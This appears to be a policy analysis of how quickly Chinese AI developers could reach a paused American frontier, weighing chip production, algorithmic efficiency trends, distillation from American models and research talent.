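Annual doubling through 2030 is fast but plausible, and would bring the middle case to about nine million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei alone could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 if China's total memory capacity reached two million wafers a month and 30% of it went to HBM. Epoch AI calls that capacity optimistic, since other estimates put it at 1.4 million wafers a month. It also had to guess the specifications of Huawei's 2030 chip. Even if Huawei made that many, Nvidia would make about seven times as much if its own output stopped growing in 2028.

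As HBM becomes less scarce, the limit shifts to the processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only HBM from Chinese suppliers for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from about threefold to ninefold. Huawei could put less memory beside each processor, but it would then need more processors from SMIC, and yield would again become the main constraint.

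Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's transistor limit from about 2030 by stacking processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. China can still buy many of the bonding machines it needs, because export controls do not cover them.

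A pause of five years or more would also give China time to bring its own lithography machines into production. Chinese DUV machines could let SMIC keep expanding under a complete foreign embargo, and Chinese EUV machines could let it make smaller transistors. Neither is likely to affect a pause that ends in 2027 or 2028, but in a pause that lasts into the 2030s they could matter more than SMIC's or CXMT's capacity as estimated today.

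## How far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

In the middle projection, China's factories would add about 28% to its stock of AI chips in the first year of a pause. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality also falls every year, because developers find better methods and training data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If it doubles, a developer can train the same model with half the chips.

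Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach it. If the gain is threefold a year, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 30,000 a year from now.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

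For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's similar guess of about fourfold a year.

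Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. This gave k = 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The range is one to 50, largely because k is so uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold.

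A simpler method is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The minimum fell sixteenfold a year by the median across score levels, and nearly sixtyfold by a weighted average. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute.

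A commenter on the post objected that the results for individual score levels ranged from almost no progress to a factor of tens of thousands, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for a follower. After taking the other literature into account, Scher estimates twentyfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

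Scher measured catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute others need to repeat an existing result falls. This is closer to the holdout's situation than frontier progress is. Scher's rate also includes whatever followers gain by training on the leader's outputs, so an estimate that uses it and adds a separate allowance for copying counts that gain twice.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

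The high estimates are hard to reconcile with how little model design has changed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a tenfold efficiency gain per year as a best guess, but notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar.

Better data probably explains part of the gain, as Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, but the models were tiny. The largest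 runs used 10^19 operations, about 1/400,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

Some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with the 22,000-fold total gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain combined. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total under a hundredfold.

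They then trained models of different sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, and found that all the improvements together reduce the compute needed 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

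A holdout with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore gain less from the same discoveries, but perhaps not much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 11 years of progress produced a total gain of about twentyfold for a model trained with 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.3, so the holdout would have got a bit under half of the leader's gain over that period. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

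The more serious problem is that a ten-year average is a poor guide to next year's progress if most of the gain came from two discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues show that the average can also mislead because it depends on the baseline. A modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, simply because developers keep training larger models, but the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

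*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A holdout with a tenth of the necessary compute would then have to wait 3.3 years for enough chips if its compute doubled annually. The Qwen comparison suggests the real constraint is looser, at least below the frontier.

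| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Very small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
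| Scher, overall view | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.8 months |

Anson Ho led both studies listed under his name and wrote Epoch AI's best guess, so these three rows are not independent. Halving times of four and eight months are reasonable values for a calculation, but the true halving time could be shorter than four months or longer than eight.

### When the frozen frontier becomes affordable

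Suppose the best model at the start of a pause needed an amount of compute C, and the holdout can spend C/10. If the requirement halves every N months, the holdout can afford the run after

N × log₂(10) = 3.3 × N months.

If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, making up for a tenfold compute disadvantage takes 27 months, or 13 months if the halving time is four months. Astral Codex Ten gives a rougher but similar estimate, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

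The holdout's own compute also grows. If it doubles every M months, the two effects add up:

months = log₂(10) ÷ (1/N + 1/M).

The table includes a case in which the holdout starts short by only a factor of three. The 28% column uses the middle projection for China's chip production in 2027.

| Starting shortage | Halving time (N) | No growth in compute | Compute grows 28% a year | Compute doubles yearly |
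|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 8 months | 27 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| Tenfold | 4 months | 13 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Threefold | 8 months | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| Threefold | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |

These are the dates on which the holdout could start the training run. It would then need perhaps three more months to finish it.

A tenfold shortage of chips is realistic for a single Chinese company. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Tenfold is too high for a national project, which could already repeat one frontier training run and would be short of chips mainly for the research that comes before such a run.

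### Why a frozen target favours the follower

Better algorithms don't help the follower close the gap if the leader has them too and keeps advancing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

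Suppose the leader trains with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10. If a discovery doubles the value of every unit and both use it, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the leader still has ten times as much. If the leader has paused at 100 and doesn't use the discovery, its advantage falls to five times, and a second doubling by the follower cuts it to two and a half.

Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect when a technology reaches a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so large developers have had almost nothing to gain from further improvement and smaller ones could catch up. A pause, however, limits only the leader's performance, so the holdout can use the same discoveries to reach that limit and then exceed it.

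Even if the frontier is frozen, a holdout could take longer than its present lag to catch up. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.39 units of capability. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.30 came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would trail by 0.39 ÷ 0.55 years, or about eight months. That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI observed between Chinese and American models.

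If the follower's supply of chips then stopped growing, it would gain only the 0.30 units a year from algorithms, and the same gap would take 16 months to close. China's lag has stayed short partly because its compute has grown quickly, through purchases, smuggling and rentals as well as its own factories. A pause combined with tight controls would stop much of that growth.

### Finding better algorithms also takes compute

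Researchers have to find efficiency improvements, and they need chips to test their ideas. The fixed value of N used so far does not account for this.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing resources used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to work out the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the original Transformer, for example, ran on a single machine with eight chips.

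About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

The requirements are rising, though. Excluding the nine, the number of operations each improvement required grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A tenth of China's four million chips would still be enough for 400 such projects at once.

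But Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in papers about successful ideas, which leaves out failed attempts, research that companies keep private, and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. That checking can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Other ideas look poor in small models but help in large ones, and a researcher without enough chips may drop them.

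AI companies' spending also suggests that experiments are a real constraint. Epoch AI finds that most of their compute goes to experiments, and that even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If small experiments were enough, companies this short of chips would presumably spend less on experiments. China's chip shortage therefore probably does little to stop its researchers from having good ideas, but it limits how many they can test at full size.

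The published values of N also reflect progress across the whole field, including the American companies that would stop. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that developers with less compute could catch up much more slowly if the leaders kept their discoveries secret, though any shared progress would still help those developers in the long run. A pause would leave fewer new American discoveries to share. If China alone found improvements half as fast as the whole field does now, a halving time of four months would become eight, and the wait in the tenfold case with no growth in compute would rise from 13 months to 27.

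### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Most of these estimates cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and Epoch AI links the change to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

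Training models to reason produced an unusually large gain. On some benchmarks the first reasoning models did as well as ordinary models with about ten times the pretraining compute, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the improvement to the arrival of the Transformer. OpenAI later used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A single discovery of that size would close a tenfold gap at once if the holdout alone could use it, but nobody can predict when the next one will come. Researchers also lack a reliable trend for reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

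The holdout's chips may suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at tasks, which is closer to serving a model to users, and Huawei's chips already serve models reasonably well.

A developer can also get better results by letting a finished model think for longer, which shifts compute from training to use. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison took a tenth of the training compute but cost more to run, because it wrote far more text for each answer. A holdout that matched the frozen frontier in this way would have the capability but could run fewer copies of the model than one would expect from its training compute.

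Models are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open-weight models and found that, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency improved about threefold a year. Newer chips add to this gain. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A paused leader that kept buying the newest chips would get most of the benefit of newer chips, and the holdout would get much less.

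### Are Chinese laboratories more efficient?

People usually cite DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip. It came out in January 2025, a month after the full version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1. By those estimates, R1 took a tenth as much compute to train as o1.

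Most of the difference has ordinary explanations. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scored 142. If Ho and colleagues' value for k is right, that gap corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. The figure for o1 also assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which was eight months older than R1. At sixfold a year, eight months of normal progress accounts for another factor of three. The remaining advantage is less than twofold, which is well within the error of a guess about o1. DeepSeek may have gained some of that advantage by training on the outputs of American models.

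Moonshot's Kimi models don't show a clear advantage either. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, which was then seven months old. Any competent developer should need much less compute to match a model of that age than the original took. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in July 2026, but it was slow and costly to run in a test of office work. Astral Codex Ten says that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese lead in efficiency, and attributes most claims of such a lead to mistakes in counting chips.

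Chinese researchers have made important discoveries. DeepSeek developed a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, and a widely known method of reinforcement learning. Of the 17 improvements in DeepSeek-V3 whose origins Barnett traced, five were DeepSeek's own, though he warns that companies tend to cite themselves. A shortage of chips may also push a laboratory to try risky ideas that save compute, while a company with a much larger training run has more to lose if an experiment fails.

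*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, credits China's open approach with letting it innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. This claim is more modest and better supported than a claim of superior efficiency. Openness also limits how long any advantage lasts, because American companies read Chinese papers and can copy what works. During a pause, American companies could save those methods for when development resumes, unless Chinese laboratories stopped publishing as they approached the frontier.

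## How much China learns from the leading American models

Chinese companies get more out of their chips partly because American companies have already shown what works. Estimating how much a pause would slow China requires knowing what fraction of its current rate of AI progress comes from American models, methods and staff.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way, into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They put smuggled chips in the second part. The count of China's chips already includes those, so the borrowed share here covers only knowledge.

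### How knowledge reaches China

Much of what China learns from the leading American models is published openly. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Readers of a paper still have to make its method work, whereas an open-weight model is a finished product that anyone can modify. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama.

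Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, passes on the stronger model's behaviour without revealing how its developer produced it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The new model does not acquire all of the stronger model's abilities, and training it still takes chips.

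Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This channel is hard to measure, and it probably matters less in AI than in some other industries, because AI advances also spread through papers and through access to the models themselves. Arbel and Tokson point out that leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades because they depend on tacit manufacturing knowledge, industrial capacity and huge investment.

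Thieves could take unpublished methods or a whole model. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which intruders stole a major AI company's proprietary data, and the AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state. Stealing a whole model would advance China in a single jump, so it should be treated as a separate scenario rather than counted as a share of monthly progress.

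A rival can also learn from seeing that something is possible. OpenAI released a first version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. It will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. If a competitor's product reveals which idea works, the laboratory needs only one month, even if the competitor publishes nothing.

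### The accusations and the counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it attributed another 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and security, gives the numbers for each company.

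| Company | Claude exchanges, February and June disclosures |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. SCSP describes the company figures in its report as allegations nobody has independently verified and lower bounds covering different periods.

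The counts show that distillation is common, but they are a poor measure of how much it helps. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by that spring. DeepSeek may have used other companies' models, or Anthropic may have missed some of its accounts. The content of the answers also matters more than their number. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to build a set of 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a training set of 20 trillion. Those tokens could still have a large effect if Moonshot used them late in training to teach the model how to reason or use tools.

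Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. But most of its examples are small, cheap models for particular tasks, and Beijing promotes distillation mainly to bring AI into factories. The review is therefore stronger evidence that Chinese industry uses American models than that the leading Chinese laboratories depend on them.

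An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both could be right. Suppose the leader gains 1.5 points a month and China gains two, of which 0.4 come from distillation. The gap narrows by 0.5 points a month, but would narrow by only 0.1 without distillation. Distillation would explain 80% of the narrowing but only 20% of China's progress, and only the second figure matters when the leader stops.

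### What the law and the companies forbid

Distillation is legal, and American companies do it too, with their own models and with Chinese open-weight ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

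Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants Washington to sanction laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that what the company calls distillation attacks are illegal, and wants it to be easier for American companies to share information about them. Companies can meanwhile close accounts and make their models' outputs less useful for training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

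### How much of Kimi K3 is American?

Kimi K3 came so close to the leading American models in July that within days the Trump administration accused its developer, Moonshot, of copying them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and he threatened sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected.

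According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Kratsios offered the public no proof, and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train such a model. The reply is convincing for pretraining, which must have started before Fable 5 came out. It is weaker for the later stages, which can take only weeks, and Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models before Fable 5's release. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

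Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation, probably mostly from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it. He also says Moonshot would have done it even for a small benefit. The size of the effort is therefore weaker evidence that it helped much, since 23 million exchanges cost little compared with a frontier training run.

Moonshot also did substantial research of its own. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports the company's statement that it got about 2.5 times as much improvement from each unit of compute as it did with K3's predecessor. One change was a new form of attention, used in three quarters of K3's attention layers, that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each new token with all earlier ones. But Moonshot also credits better data, some of which may have come from Claude, so not all of the gain can be attributed to its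 own research.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, made a rough breakdown of K3's capabilities by source shortly after its release. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, uses this breakdown to argue that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The essay calls this speculation, says it is unclear how confident Leech is, and proposes that someone measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models. Benchmarks cannot measure this, because a model gets the same score whether it learned to solve a problem by itself or from Claude.

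Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. According to *America First*, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and says Moonshot developed its work on swarms of agents itself. He concludes that ending the extraction of American models would slow China but not stop it. Laboratories that produce ideas worth copying would keep advancing during an American pause, so it is implausible that the borrowed share of China's progress is near 100%.

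### Autumn 2026 as a partial experiment

Two American measures made it harder for China to learn from American models in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and the Commerce Department's rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times a week later, covers two companies affected by both.

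Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The release was delayed, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the work. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

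Moonshot's forecast is better evidence about chips than about distillation. The company rents computing power abroad to train its models, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing K3. Moonshot also predicted the doubling for a complete cut-off. It may keep some of its computing power, since it is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

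Z.ai's delay is more useful evidence, because the first part of it came before the chip rule. Its previous model of comparable importance, GLM-5.2, came out in June. If the interval to GLM-5.5 grew from five months to six and a half, Z.ai's work slowed by a little under a quarter. The safeguards caused only part of that slowdown. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of the model Z.ai has been building on, and a project that large might have run late anyway. But the safeguards blocked only some distillation. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and Z.ai could have done the same.

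Tencent, which was not among the four companies in SCSP's count, is a rough comparison. It said in November that its next model would be late too. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). So a chip shortage may be enough to delay a model, even at a company nobody has publicly accused of large-scale distillation.

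The effects of the two measures are hard to separate, even in principle. Anthropic notes that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so restricting chips also reduces how much it can learn from the outputs of American models. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people at a company that has missed a deadline have a reason to blame the US government.

In late November, Ahmed reported a forecast of a nine-month gap. That forecast cannot settle the matter either, because new American releases had already widened the gap and the chip rule was only eight days old.

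A pause would also differ from these measures because American models would stop improving, while Chinese laboratories could keep the same access to them as before. In autumn 2026, the models kept improving, but Chinese laboratories lost some of their access.

### Would an American pause slow China too?

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause would slow China's progress, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms and models to steal. *America First* points out a tension in the usual objection to a pause. People who say that China progresses by copying America sometimes also say that China would race ahead if America stopped. If most of China's progress depended on American progress, an American pause would nearly stop China's progress too.

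The slowdown would come mainly near the end, because most channels stay open until China reaches the frozen frontier.

| Channel | Until China reaches the frozen frontier | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Old papers remain, and few new ones appear | Little help |
| Open weights | Existing models remain | No American model ahead |
| Distillation | Continues while the models are on sale | Ends as a source of new abilities |
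| Staff who move | May increase if the leader's researchers lose interesting work | Some help from unpublished ideas |
| Theft | Remains possible | Some help from unpublished ideas |
| Knowing what is possible | Every ability at the frontier is already proven | Ends |

Chinese developers could also copy an American model more thoroughly during a pause, because no newer model would replace it. Moonshot had at most 37 days with Fable 5 before it released K3, and a one-year pause would give it almost ten times as long with the best public model. Older models can still help train new ones. In a paper from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to help train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. If the pause forced American companies to use all their chips to serve customers, their models' answers would probably become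 cheaper too.

The leader can weaken this reply by controlling access. Its companies could spend the pause improving safeguards and security, without having to protect a new model every few months. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when AI surpasses humans. But a company that restricts its best model too heavily loses legitimate customers, so it would probably still tolerate some leakage.

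Losing American help could also make Chinese laboratories better at their own research. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A former ByteDance researcher, whom Anthropic cites, says Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building data pipelines. They could build their own if they had to. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, on 23 November while its larger model was delayed, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

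Being forced to find new methods probably makes up for only part of what a laboratory loses, since testing those methods also takes chips. GLM-5.4 is at most weak evidence that this pressure helps, because the comparison comes from Z.ai itself and its engineers presumably began the design well before November.

### Low, middle and high values

Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress depends on the leading American models, but existing estimates allow a rough calculation. The AI Futures Project guesses that China would take about a year to catch up, starting from an American lead of four to eight months and allowing for how much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. If China's progress slowed at once and nothing else changed, a catch-up time of 12 months would imply that China borrows 33% of its speed if it is eight months behind, 42% if it is seven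 months behind, and 58% if it is five months behind. These shares are calculated from the project's guess of a year, so they do not test that judgement.

| | Borrowed share | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | Z.ai's delay is typical, and Chinese laboratories replace some of the lost help with their own research |
| Middle | 40% | China trails by seven or eight months and would need a year to catch up |
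| High | 60% | China trails by only about five months and would still need a year |

The low value is higher than what Z.ai seems to have lost from the safeguards alone, because it also allows for learning from papers, staff and the distillation that the safeguards failed to stop. A value much above 60% would be hard to reconcile with the original research in R1 and K3.

If 40% of China's progress is borrowed, China would start a pause at close to its present speed and gradually slow toward 60% of that speed. The drop would come much sooner if the leader also withdrew its best models from sale.

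## Research talent, and how far AI can replace it

In the middle estimate, China's own research supplies about 60% of its AI progress, and that research needs people as well as chips. China has many able AI researchers, but few have worked on training runs as large as the leading American ones. AI is also starting to do part of the research, which could matter more than the number of researchers or their experience.

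### Where top researchers train and work

Analysts usually count top AI researchers by looking at who wrote the papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting and traced where their almost 4,000 authors had studied and worked. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give comparable figures for earlier years.

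| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Share of those graduates who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist adds that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues.

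These figures probably overstate China's strength at the frontier. Chinese academics often need conference papers to be promoted, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. "Top" is also a loose label, since NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions. The count is good evidence that China has a very large number of competent AI researchers, but weak evidence about where the best few hundred work.

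American AI also depends heavily on people from China. About 35% of the authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as in the United States.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) avoids some of these problems because it looks at people who built a near-frontier model. It traces the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, and establishes affiliations for 201 of them. Stanford HAI reports that 111 of those 201 had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held a research position in the United States, most for a year or less, according to the Hoover Institution.

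In June 2026 the Hoover Institution released an update covering seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers, almost the same share as before the update. But only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience is more common among DeepSeek's core staff than among its staff as a whole. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most cited group.

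The Economist says that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Some could still have had foreign affiliations, because a short research visit counts as an affiliation but doesn't lead to a degree. A pause that stopped Chinese students from going to the United States wouldn't affect DeepSeek's present team, whom it already employs, and would affect the supply of senior researchers only years later.

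### Going home, staying and leaving

Established Chinese researchers in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later. Ten had gone to China and three elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

The Economist found more movement. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two results differ because Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group who already had careers in the United States, while The Economist's figure includes recent graduates choosing a first job. China is gaining mainly from young researchers who never leave or who return early.

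Beijing is also making it harder for top AI staff to leave. Those at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in 2026. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. The requirement isn't a total ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that separate border rules, which took effect on 15 September, let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security.

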